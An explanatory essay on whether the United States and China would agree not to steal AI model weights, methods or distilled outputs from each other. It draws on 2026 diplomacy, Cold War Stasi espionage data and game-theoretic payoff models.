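# Why leading and trailing AI powers would, or would not, agree not to steal from each other

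## What would a no-theft commitment between AI powers cover?

A no-theft commitment is a mutual promise by states not to steal, or knowingly help others steal, artificial intelligence (AI) technology from each other's developers. The obvious candidates are the United States and China, whose companies build the most powerful AI models. As of early December 2026, they had no such agreement. Their closest agreement is a 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft, which predates the AI models they now compete over. Their AI talks, which began in 2026, have produced a plan to warn each other of serious incidents but no known promise not to steal.

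The leading state is the one whose developers have the most capable AI at a given time. A trailing state is a rival whose developers are behind but able to compete. The capability gap is the distance between the two, which analysts usually give in months. In 2026 the United States leads. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe China as slightly behind.

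### What there is to steal

Training an AI model produces a large file of numbers, called the model weights, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without paying for the training. To take the weights, a thief has to break into the developer's systems or get an employee to carry the file out, and almost everyone would call this theft.

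Developers also keep algorithmic secrets, unpublished methods for building or training models better or more cheaply. These are harder for a commitment to cover, because an engineer can leave with a method in her head, and it is unclear which methods are secrets and which are ordinary know-how that people take from job to job. A stolen method may also stay useful longer than a stolen model, since the thief can use it again to build the next model.

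Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, is the disputed case. The copier needs only hosted access, meaning use of the model through its owner's servers. It sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model to answer the same way. The weights never leave the owner's machines. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University points out that developers widely use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models that perform nearly as well as larger ones. She calls its legal status ambiguous and adds that American firms have used similar methods among themselves. American officials call it stealing when Chinese firms do it to American models. The two governments could therefore agree to ban "theft of AI technology" and still disagree about whether the ban covers distillation, the practice they dispute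 most.

The promise would bind states. An intelligence service could not hack a foreign developer or recruit its staff to steal from it, and a ministry could not pay a company to do so or give it stolen files. It is less clear whether a government would also have to stop private firms from stealing on their own, since a ministry that knows about a firm's campaign and does nothing has arguably not helped it.

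The commitment would not end espionage in general either. In November 2025 the American developer Anthropic disclosed that a suspected Chinese state-linked group had used its Claude model to automate spying on roughly 30 organizations (discussed in Imran Khalid, 2026, *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances*). A no-theft commitment would cover such spying only if it targeted an AI developer's technology. Buying products, hiring people and downloading published work would remain lawful.

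### The same words at different prices

A state that signs gives up what it would have stolen from the other side and gains protection for what the other side would have stolen from it. This looks like a good trade for the leading state. Its developers have better models and generally better methods, so a rival could steal more from it than it could steal from the rival. The trailing state gives up a possible shortcut to the frontier in return for protection of models that the leader has already surpassed.

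China's habit of publishing its models widens the difference. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) note in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that China's models are almost all open source, so anyone can download and modify them. An American agency has no reason to steal weights that are free to download. It might still want a Chinese developer's unpublished methods, because a company that is behind overall can be ahead on a particular technique. The American promise is therefore worth something, though less than the Chinese one.

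Lim and Kok report that Beijing has objected to AI safety measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. If theft helps China catch up faster, a no-theft commitment that China kept would also restrict that ability, even if its wording treated both sides equally.

### The accusations of 2026

In the spring of 2026, Washington began treating distillation as a foreign policy issue. The House Select Committee on China published a report titled *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*. On April 24, the State Department cabled American diplomats worldwide, telling them to raise the "extraction and distillation" of American models with their foreign counterparts. The cable, seen by Reuters and described in the introduction to Xiao's essay, accused Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of widespread efforts to steal intellectual property from American labs. Xiao, writing a day earlier, saw the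 controversy as part of a larger change in which Washington had come to treat slowing its competitors as no less important than staying ahead of them.

On July 16 the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Six days later Michael Kratsios, the White House technology director, accused Moonshot on X of running a covert industrial campaign to build it with know-how from Anthropic. He was referring to Claude Fable 5, a model to which Anthropic had restored global access on July 1.

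Moonshot credited K3's gains to its own network design. Independent researchers quoted by Khalid also doubted the charge. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute thought there had not been enough time, because Moonshot would have had to generate the data, train a very large model and ship it in the fifteen days between July 1 and K3's release. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute argued that distillation matters less each year, since every laboratory would already be at the frontier if copying outputs were enough.

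The dates fit the accusation slightly better than Hancock allowed. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic first released Fable 5 on June 9 and withdrew it after the US government restricted foreign access on June 12. Anyone who collected its answers in those few days had about five weeks before K3 came out. That is very little time to train a model of this size from scratch, but a developer can also use a rival's answers to refine a nearly finished model, which takes far less time. The timing argument also doesn't rule out that Moonshot had learned from older Anthropic models. Lambert's point is about how much distillation is worth, and a company might distill a rival's model even if it gains little from doing so.

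None of this shows that Moonshot did it. According to Khalid, the administration had published no proof by mid-September, so outsiders are left to argue about what was feasible.

On September 8 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, widened the charge by formally accusing six Chinese firms, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns". The agencies said the campaigns had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". Lim and Kok report that China called the accusation "groundless".

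An accusation of "awareness" goes further than saying that private companies broke the rules, but stops short of saying that the Chinese state ordered or helped them. A promise not to "knowingly help" would not cover a state that was aware of the theft but did not help. The Chinese denial also makes any bargain harder, because a government that says its companies have taken nothing cannot easily ask for something in return for making them stop.

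### What the two governments have agreed

The talks on AI began with a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", and on May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue. Both states have an interest in preventing criminals and terrorists from stealing models, but a protocol to do this would not require either state to stop stealing from the other.

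Distillation seems to have been on the American agenda for the September talks. A week beforehand, Khalid listed the agenda items as joint monitoring for AI-enabled cyberattacks, self-policing by American and Chinese laboratories that would also share threat information, and the American allegations about distillation. Other accounts don't mention distillation. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the Americans meant to raise cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), published four days before the meeting, carried a statement in which Bessent promised a discussion of "shared risks" covering both open-weight and closed-weight models.

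The delegations met in New York on September 20. Bessent proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and presented this as a communication channel, well short of a treaty. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment were excluded, though these are what Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen. China's official news agency, Xinhua, listed AI among the subjects but did not mention the American proposal, Stanciuc reports. George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that more sensitive matters such as distillation could come up in future meetings, which suggests distillation got little time at this one.

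Trump and Xi met in Washington four days later. The White House fact sheet on the summit announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, which Trump prefers to call "super intelligence." The next exchange was due by November. The fact sheet's passage on AI, as it appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), does not mention theft or distillation. China's foreign ministry confirmed the incident channel in a one-page statement that ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) calls light on details. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it was unclear what sort of incident would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

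Bessent described the purpose of the dialogue again in a speech on November 10. The aims reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) were to guard against shared risks, prevent misunderstandings, exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and keep human judgment in command, with no mention of theft.

The leaders met again for an hour on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. According to the Chinese government's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, and the two sides agreed to draw up an "action plan" for their overall relationship. Bessent gave the main American account, telling CNBC the next day that Trump and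 Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. He also said, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

A no-theft commitment between AI powers could cover model weights, training code and unpublished algorithms, whether taken by hacking or by recruiting insiders. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China was narrower. Each government pledged not to conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. An AI agreement based on that wording might not cover theft for military purposes or by human agents. The parties would also need to decide whether to cover distillation, in which a developer trains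 a model on the outputs of a competitor's model.

The other documents from Shenzhen add little. The APEC leaders' joint statement encourages a "voluntary exchange of good practices" and warns of data breaches and malicious uses of technology, according to *APEC live* (2026), Nikkei Asia's running account of the summit. A separate statement by China, the United States and Russia covers oil, nuclear risk, reform of the United Nations and the International Criminal Court. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

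Both governments' public accounts of these meetings cover incidents, testing and human control, and neither side has announced a promise about theft or distillation. This is good evidence that no public promise exists, but weaker evidence that nobody raised the subject, because governments leave disagreements out of such statements when they want a summit to look friendly.

The next occasion is the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami in mid-December. On December 5, RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported that Trump said Xi would attend. The two leaders already have tariff cuts to discuss there, as well as the future of the trade truce, which expires on January 10, 2027.

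### Whether theft belongs in the talks

Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, has suggested that the dialogue could become a mechanism for managing crises, in which the two governments set red lines. His list includes model theft, along with AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and use by third parties. In a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, MacCarthy and Schonander reply that this is more than anyone can reasonably hope for in the next phase. They want technical experts to compare notes on a short list of risks, and would leave red lines until a long period of contact has restored some trust. Chen similarly thinks that trust has to come before substance.

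Khalid objects on tactical grounds. He says both governments face the problems of cyberattacks and sharing threat data, but only one has a grievance about distillation. He expects the Americans to get nothing if they lead with that grievance. He also suspects that Washington wants to use the accusation as leverage over market access, procurement and data flows, and doubts that Beijing would trade away its technological self-sufficiency for relief.

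MacCarthy and Schonander draw on Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment's idea of "parallel" action, in which each side does what it thinks wise for its own reasons, regardless of what the other does. Their example is from 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each would have held to that policy anyway, so they only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. A promise not to steal AI technology fits this model poorly. The leading state would readily make it, but the trailing state has no obvious reason of its own to stop stealing and would probably need an incentive from someone else.

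## How much does each side gain by stealing?

That incentive depends on what the trailing state would give up. A stolen model saves money and time, but it goes out of date within months, and it helps only a thief who has the chips to run it and engineers who can build on it.

### What a stolen model saves

In a 2024 report, the American research organization RAND described model weights as the product of large investments in data, algorithms and computing power. A thief avoids much of that spending, though how much depends on what one counts. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model used $5.6 million worth of computing. That figure left out earlier research and experiments, and analysts put the company's total hardware spending at well over $500 million, according to a later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).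 Stealing a model like V3 would save the thief the cost of the training run and the research behind it, but the thief would still have to pay for chips to run the copy.

The American and Chinese governments are so rich that time is probably worth more to them than money. A state that is six months behind and steals the leader's best model gains six months. It would have had an equivalent model six months later anyway, so the benefit ends then unless the state has used the stolen model to do something lasting. Leads in AI can also shrink quickly. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Copying may explain some of that, and a percentage doesn't translate directly into months, but a model stolen at the start of that period would not have kept its advantage for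 long.

A model by Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts this reasoning into a formula. An actor without access to an AI model waits for an adequate substitute, which could come from its own research, theft, distillation or a competitor's release. Each route succeeds at random at a constant yearly rate, and the rates add up to a total, λ. The expected wait is 1/λ years. If immediate access would add capability q, then the expected advantage that remains after t years is

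q × e^(−λt)

because by then the actor may well have found a substitute. Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries is λ = 0.95, an expected wait of just over a year. At that rate immediate access keeps 62 percent of its value after six months, 39 percent after a year and 15 percent after two.

Commey built the model to study when developers should release their weights, and the 0.95 is an assumption. The same arithmetic can still be used to estimate how long a no-theft commitment would delay a state. If theft supplied a quarter of the total rate, a state that gave it up would expect to wait about 17 months for a substitute, up from between 12 and 13. The added delay would be shorter for a state with better routes other than theft.

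The AI policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate in April that Chinese AI scientists and engineers are "genuinely innovative". She said distillation clearly helps Chinese companies, but several other factors, some legitimate and some not, matter at least as much. If she is right, China would give up less by agreeing not to steal than American officials tend to assume, and the agreement would slow China down less than they might hope.

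Computing power limits what a thief can do with a stolen model. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state could make money by selling access to one, since it would lack the data centers to match the owner's prices. The owner might also recognize the model if it had trained it to respond in a peculiar way to a secret phrase, which it could then try on a suspected copy. A state would therefore probably use the model quietly, for hacking, weapons development or research, and its supply of chips would determine how many copies it could run.

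Banerjee also points out that frontier weights are worth little extra if free models are only a couple of months behind. The exception is an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* likewise identifies models still in testing and specialized models for AI research as particularly valuable targets for Beijing.

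### Weights and methods

Stolen weights give immediate capability, since the thief can run and adapt the model without doing any research. A stolen method gives what Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call a "generative advantage", because the thief can apply it to every later model it trains. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the answers they prefer. A rival that learned the technique before its publication could have made each of its own later models much more useful, although it would have had no new model to run right away.

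According to the same report, the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stealing one method that halves it again would therefore give the thief about eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. It would also help training as much as doubling the thief's chips, which matters to a state that cannot buy all the chips it wants because of export controls. The gain lasts until the thief would have found the method itself, or until something better replaces it. An informant who keeps sending new methods provides a larger gain by speeding up the thief's progress for as long as the informant stays in place.

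Stealing a model's weights usually gives the thief only a one-time jump in capability, because the weights reveal little about how the developer made the model. Banerjee says they show the model's architecture and not much else, though anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets too. A model that can do AI research could give the thief more than a one-time jump, because the thief could use it to speed up their own research. In Banerjee's example, such a model makes its owner's research five times faster.

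A thief needs more resources to use stolen methods than to use stolen weights. A training recipe is of little use to someone without the computing power, data and engineers to carry it out. Economists call the ability to use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", which for AI includes skills, equipment and computing power.

### What East Germany got from its spies

The best measurement of what a trailing state gains by stealing comes from the Cold War. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) used the records of the Stasi, East Germany's Ministry for State Security, to estimate how much its spying in the West helped East German industry between 1970 and 1989. They found that without this spying, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. Total factor productivity is the part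 of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, and it largely reflects technology and how well firms use it.

The Stasi logged its informants' material in a database called SIRA, which survived the fall of the regime by luck. Glitz and Meyersson (2017) describe it in detail in an earlier working paper with the same title. SIRA lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information from 2,968 informants, and Stasi evaluators tagged each piece with keywords. Glitz and Meyersson matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could to 16 industrial sectors. More than 100,000 pieces concerned computers and electronics, about three times as many as the next sector, chemicals.

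East German companies could order stolen technology from the Stasi. In November 1986, Wolfgang Biermann of Carl Zeiss Jena, an optics company, applied to the Stasi for documents and samples of the one-megabit memory chip. Between May and September 1988, informants delivered a sample chip and information on how to make highly integrated circuits. According to the records, these deliveries only partly met his request.

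For productivity, Glitz and Meyersson used figures on output, employment and investment that the researcher Gerhard Heske had reconstructed for both Germanies, partly from internal documents that East Germany never published. For each sector they then estimated an equation of this form:

change in ln(W/E) = ρ × (S/Y) + η × P − θ × ln(W/E) + sector effects + period effects + error

W and E are West and East German productivity, so ln(W/E) is the gap between them. S is the number of pieces of information the Stasi received over three years, Y is the sector's output in East Germany, and P is the difference in patenting, which stands in for ordinary research. The left side is the change in the gap over the following three years. A negative ρ means espionage narrowed the gap.

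In the working paper, ρ is −0.049, so an increase of one standard deviation in the flow of information (1.4 pieces per million euros of output) narrowed the gap by 6.9 percentage points.

That estimate could be misleading if the Stasi sent its spies to sectors where East Germany was about to catch up anyway, or where the West was inventing most. Glitz and Meyersson therefore used the informants already active in 1970 to predict how much information the Stasi would later receive about each sector, since it had placed them before it could know how the sectors would develop. A separate test used the departure of productive informants, many of whom had probably retired, changed jobs or come close to exposure. The two tests gave larger effects than the basic estimate, −0.066 and −0.121, though the differences were not statistically significant.

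They also tested whether the material the Stasi gathered could "explain" productivity gaps between West Germany and 18 other developed countries, which had never received it. Overall, it could not. The gap between East and West Germany narrowed because East Germany grew faster, with no sign of slower growth in the West.

This is good evidence that espionage helped East Germany, but how much it helped is less certain because the estimate differs between versions of the research. The 2017 simulation implies that the East-to-West productivity ratio would have been about 6 percent lower without espionage, less than half the published figure. BSE Focus' *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of a working-paper version, reports that the gap would have been 9.5 percent bigger without espionage. All of these effects are small compared with the gap. In 1989, after two decades of spying,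 West German productivity was still 189 percent higher than East Germany's.

East Germany's spying was very cheap, however. The last head of the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch put its yearly operating budget in the late 1980s at 17.5 million East German marks and 13.5 million West German marks. Glitz and Meyersson estimate that the spying was worth around 7.3 billion West German marks in 1988. Even if their estimate is ten times too high, East Germany had no financial reason to stop.

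Part of what East Germany gained by spying replaced the work of its own inventors. Sectors that received more stolen information later filed fewer patents. In the working paper's simulation, an East Germany without spies does more of its own research, which makes up for roughly a quarter of what it loses by not stealing. A trailing state that kept a no-theft commitment might also recover some of its losses by doing more research itself.

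### Being further behind does not always mean more to gain

A state that is far behind may gain less by stealing, even though it has more to steal. Glitz and Meyersson sorted their observations into quarters by the size of the productivity gap and estimated ρ for each. It was −0.388 where the gap was smallest, then −0.128 and −0.065, and −0.032 where the gap was largest. They could not distinguish the last figure from zero. A stolen document most helped sectors that were already close to West German standards, presumably because their engineers could understand and use it.

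A trailing state therefore probably gains the most from stealing when it is fairly close to the frontier, because a state far behind can use little of what it steals and a state that has caught up has little left to take. China was roughly in this position in 2026, when it had capable laboratories and was months behind. The leading state most wants a no-theft promise from a rival that can use its technology, but such a rival gives up the most by making one.

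The pattern may not fully apply to AI. East Germany matched or beat West German productivity only in food and tobacco, coking and petroleum, and utilities, so the observations nearest the frontier probably come mostly from old, slow-moving industries. East Germany was far behind in computers and electronics, the industry in the data closest to AI. West Germany's lead there grew from 376 percent in 1972 to 416 percent in 1989, and in the working paper's simulation it reaches 562 percent without espionage.

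The simulation shows a large benefit for electronics, a backward sector, but it applies the average effect across all sectors to the enormous haul of electronics documents. If backward sectors got less out of each document, as the comparison by quarters suggests, 562 percent is too high. Either way, the spies at best kept East German electronics from falling behind even faster.

The number of thefts is also a poor guide to their value. Stasi evaluators gave the top mark to only 2.8 percent of the pieces of information they graded, and these had by far the largest estimated effect on productivity. The theft of thousands of routine documents could hurt an AI developer less than the theft of one good idea.

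### Weapons are harder to copy than weights

Gilli and Gilli (2018), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, doubt that stealing military technology helps a trailing state much. They argue that modern weapons are so complex that imitation no longer saves time or money. This contradicts the common idea, called the "advantage of backwardness", that rising states can catch up cheaply by using the research of the most advanced ones. Imitation worked better when weapons were simpler. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's Dreadnought, whereas China has struggled to bring its fighter jets up to American standards.

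Others are less pessimistic about imitation. A commentary in China-US Focus argues that copying American technology lets China spend less and produce new hardware faster, though a backward state can waste the opportunity. *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony to a US congressional commission (USCC), attributes China's better weapons to improved manufacturing at home combined with foreign technology acquired through trade and espionage. The Chinese case fits the East German evidence, since stolen designs became useful once Chinese factories could build from them.

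Much of Gilli and Gilli's argument does not apply to model weights. Someone who steals the drawings of a jet engine still has to make the engine, which takes the right alloys and people who know how to work them. A weights file is already the finished product. On suitable chips, it works as well for the thief as for the owner, and the thief can make as many copies as they want.

The thief still has to make the stolen model run efficiently on whatever chips it has, fit the model into its military or intelligence systems, and eventually train a successor. Advanced chips are much more like fighter jets than like weights, because a country cannot make them just by stealing the design. Some of the most important methods are simple enough to explain in a conversation, while others take tens of thousands of lines of code.

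*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how these limits might work together. In its scenario, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads a fictional Chinese one, DeepCent, by about six months, and China has about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power. China's leaders think they may get only one chance to steal OpenBrain's weights, so they have to decide whether to take the current model or wait for a better one.

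In the fictional scenario AI 2027, China waits until February 2027 to steal Agent-2, a model that triples the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. Its spies use an insider's credentials to copy the model's weights in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. OpenBrain notices, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks that do little immediate damage.

By August, DeepCent is using Agent-2 but still progresses half as fast as OpenBrain, mainly because it has less computing power. It is two months behind, and the gap is more likely to grow than shrink. Russian spies in the story also routinely steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no notable AI project that could use them.

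The theft in *AI 2027* and its results are invented, so they are not evidence of what a real theft would achieve. Even in the story, the gap narrows partly because China pools its laboratories' researchers and computing power. The scenario does illustrate how a state with too few chips could remain behind even with a perfect copy of its rival's model.

### What the victim loses

The leading state's loss need not equal the trailing state's gain. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) covers 164 publicly known cases of espionage against American firms from 1995 to 2024. China was the beneficiary in 80 percent of them. After a successful theft, the victim's revenue and research spending fell by about 40 percent within five years. Firms where the spies failed showed no such drop, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses.

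American exports in the affected sectors also fell by 40 percent over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that China gained a larger share of the world market. They are less sure of this result, because Chinese exports rose even in sectors where the espionage had failed. Export figures also don't measure what China gained in its home market or in military strength.

If the victim loses more than the thief gains, the leading state could pay the trailing state to stop, and both would be better off. A government might still reject this deal because it counts its rival's losses as a gain for itself, or because it wants to keep stealing as insurance against domination by a state with far better AI.

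AI developers may also suffer less from theft than the firms in this study. Kao and Tadepalli found the largest revenue losses in industries that spend relatively little on research, where firms rely on established technology. A leading AI developer replaces its best model often, so part of what a thief takes would soon have lost its value anyway.

### What the leading state could steal

The leading state has better models, but its rival may have better methods for particular tasks. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks despite using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. Developers with few chips have a strong reason to look for efficient methods, and those are what an American spy would be most likely to find worth copying.

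A method that reduces the computing a model needs could be worth more to the leading state than to the state that invented it. Halving that computing is like doubling the number of chips, and a developer with more chips gains more from doubling them. But DeepSeek described many of its methods in public technical reports, so American developers could learn those without stealing.

The leading state probably cares more about warning. It wants to know how far behind its rival is, what the rival's unreleased models can do, and whether its armed forces are using them. Western spies in East Germany similarly concentrated on politics and the military. Glitz and Meyersson found no sign of West German industrial espionage on any meaningful scale, and describe the flow of technology as "overwhelmingly a one-way street". One Stasi general boasted that about 90 percent of Western sources in East Germany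 were double agents, so the West may not have had much choice.

A no-theft commitment would still allow most of this intelligence work. For example, a spy could copy an official's report on a new model's test results without taking the model itself. But the surest way to find out what an unreleased model can do is to run it, which requires the weights. By signing, the leading state would therefore give up some warning of what its rival's models can do, and that might matter more to it than any method it could have stolen.

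### Why publishing leaves less to protect

Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their models, so a thief would have reason to steal one of those models only between the end of training and its release. A promise not to steal would therefore protect mainly unreleased models and unpublished methods in China, while in the United States it would also protect the closed models that companies sell access to, some of which are better than anything China has. American developers can already study and build on published Chinese models without breaking such a promise. China benefits from American openness in the same way, and its military already uses American open-source models, according to The Cipher Brief.

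Protection from American spies would be worth more to China if its developers kept their best models private. But they would lose whatever they gain from publishing, including the outside users and researchers who improve their models for free.

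## Why does a bare promise fail when one side is far ahead?

A bare promise comes with no payment for keeping it and no punishment for breaking it. No court can enforce one between the United States and China, so it would last only while each government preferred keeping it to stealing again. Rival states do sometimes restrain themselves on these terms, usually because they expect to deal with each other for a long time and both would lose if the restraint broke down. But a trailing state may not lose if it could gain a lot by stealing and has little that its rival would want to steal.

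### The prisoner's dilemma and repeated play

The standard model of rivals who fail to cooperate is the prisoner's dilemma. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) retells the story behind it. The police hold two suspects but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both get light sentences. If only one informs, the informer goes free and the other gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get moderate sentences. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

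*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defines a prisoner's dilemma as a game in which each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Theft between two equally advanced AI powers could fit this definition. Each gains by stealing, since holding back would not stop the other's spies. But if each loses more to the other's spies than it gains from its own, both would prefer that neither stole.

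A promise not to steal is more likely to hold if the two states expect to face each other every year. Each can promise to refrain as long as its rival does, and threaten to go back to stealing if it doesn't. The rival then has to weigh what it could steal in one year against many years of protection from theft. According to Oye, this works only if the states expect to keep dealing with each other, care enough about the future, and can tell when the other side has cheated. The payoffs also mustn't change much from one round to the next, a condition he considers quite restrictive in practice.

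Folk theorems in game theory show that sufficiently patient players in a repeated game can sustain almost any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure without the other's help. Mutual restraint meets this condition in a prisoner's dilemma, but it may not when one side is far ahead.

### When the trailing state prefers mutual theft

An invented example makes the difference concrete. It comes from no published study, and its numbers are not estimates. Suppose that stealing brings the trailing state 10 a year, while the leading state's spies cost it 2. The leading state gains only 1 a year by stealing and loses 15 to the trailing state's spies. The yearly payoffs are then:

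| | Trailing state | Leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Only this state steals | 10 | 1 |
| Neither steals | 0 | 0 |
| Both steal | 8 | −14 |
| Only the other state steals | −2 | −15 |

The leading state ranks these outcomes like a suspect in the prisoner's dilemma. It would most like to steal alone, but it much prefers mutual restraint to mutual theft. The trailing state prefers mutual theft, which leaves it 8 ahead every year. It can guarantee itself at least that much by stealing, since the worst the leader can do is steal too. A bare promise offers it 0 a year, so it does better by stealing, however patient it is.

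Oye calls a game Deadlock if at least one player prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. He says coordinating policy cannot benefit both sides in such a game, so conflict is inevitable. He advises analysts who observe conflict to consider whether the game is Deadlock before asking why the parties failed to achieve a common interest.

Several commentators want the American and Chinese governments to build trust before they take up harder subjects. Trust would help in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side may hold back only if it believes the other will. It would not help when one side is far ahead, because the trailing state could refuse to sign even if it were certain that the leader would keep its word.

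Both states might even prefer mutual theft to a no-theft commitment. Whitney and Gaisford (1999), in *An Inquiry Into the Rationale for Economic Espionage*, find that two producing countries that spy on each other can both end up better off, because the spying transfers technology in both directions. Kao and Tadepalli found heavy losses among American victims, which suggests that the United States is not in this position, though American spies could still bring in more than those victims lose.

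The game is Deadlock only if the trailing state gains more from its own theft than it loses to the other side's. A state that is far behind may not gain that much if it can't use what it steals.

### What the trailing state needs

The leading state could offer something in return, which economists call a side payment. To find how large it must be, let G be what a state gains each year by stealing, L what it loses each year to the other state's theft, and d the weight it puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If d is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next year counts as much as 9 now.

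The victim detects theft in any given year with probability p. If it does, the deal ends permanently, both states steal every year from then on, and the state that was caught also incurs a penalty of S a year. While the deal lasts, the leading state pays the trailing state x a year.

Suppose the trailing state breaks its promise this year. It gains G at once and still collects this year's payment. With probability p the leader finds out, and from next year the trailing state gets G − L − S a year, when it could have had x. A yearly loss that starts next year and never stops is worth d/(1 − d) times its yearly size today, or nine times if d is 0.9. The trailing state therefore keeps its promise only if

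G ≤ p × d/(1 − d) × [x − (G − L − S)]

Solving for x gives the smallest payment that works:

x = (G − L − S) + G(1 − d)/(dp)

The trailing state faces the same choice every year, so we only need to check whether it gains from stealing in a single year. If it doesn't, it won't gain from stealing repeatedly either.

The G − L − S part of the payment replaces what the trailing state would have earned from mutual theft. The rest, G(1 − d)/(dp), is a premium for honesty, large enough that the state would rather keep collecting the payment than risk the deal for a quick gain. As the state becomes more patient and d approaches 1, the premium shrinks to nothing. Patience does not reduce G − L − S, so a promise with no payment fails whenever that amount is positive.

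With d = 0.9, p = 0.5 and no penalty, a trailing state with G = 10 and L = 2 needs 8 a year to replace the profits of mutual theft, plus a premium of about 2.2. The total is about 10.2 a year, slightly more than the value of everything it steals.

### What the leading state will pay

The leading state can cheat too, most simply by not paying. The trailing state would notice at once, so the odds of detecting theft don't matter here. A leader that meant to break the deal would also steal that year, before the trailing state could respond. With G and L now standing for the leader's own gain and loss, it would save x and gain G this year. From next year it would be back to mutual theft, which is worse for it than paying by L − G − x a year. It keeps paying only if

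x + G ≤ d/(1 − d) × (L − G − x)

which simplifies to

x ≤ dL − G

A leader that gains 1 a year from stealing (G = 1) and loses 15 a year to theft (L = 15) will pay up to 12.5 a year for a deal. The trailing state needs at least 10.2, so any payment between 10.2 and 12.5 can support one. If the leader loses only 10 a year to theft, it will pay at most 8, which is too little for the trailing state to agree.

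Ending the theft would make the leader better off by 9 a year and the trailing state worse off by 8, for a joint gain of 1. If a court could enforce the contract, a payment of 8.5 would leave both ahead. Without a court, the trailing state wants another 2.2 to stay honest, and the leader's temptation to cheat reduces what it can credibly promise by 1. The joint gain is too small to cover both. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides would like fails because at least one of them would later have reason to break it.

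### Rescuing the failed deal

Suppose the leader still loses only 10 a year. Three changes might save the deal, with very different results:

| Change to the failed deal | Trailing state needs at least | Leading state will pay at most | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 8 | No |
| Penalty of 4 a year after detection | 6.2 | 8 | Yes |
| Payment costs the leader half its worth | 10.2 | 16 | Yes |
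| Certain detection | 9.1 | 8 | No |

A penalty of 4 a year reduces the payment needed to 6.2, and a penalty of 10.2 would make payment unnecessary. This assumes that the leader punishes theft whether or not the thief has signed the deal. If only signatories risked the penalty, the trailing state could stay out, steal freely and keep its 8 a year. It would then want at least 8 to sign, which is the most the leader would pay.

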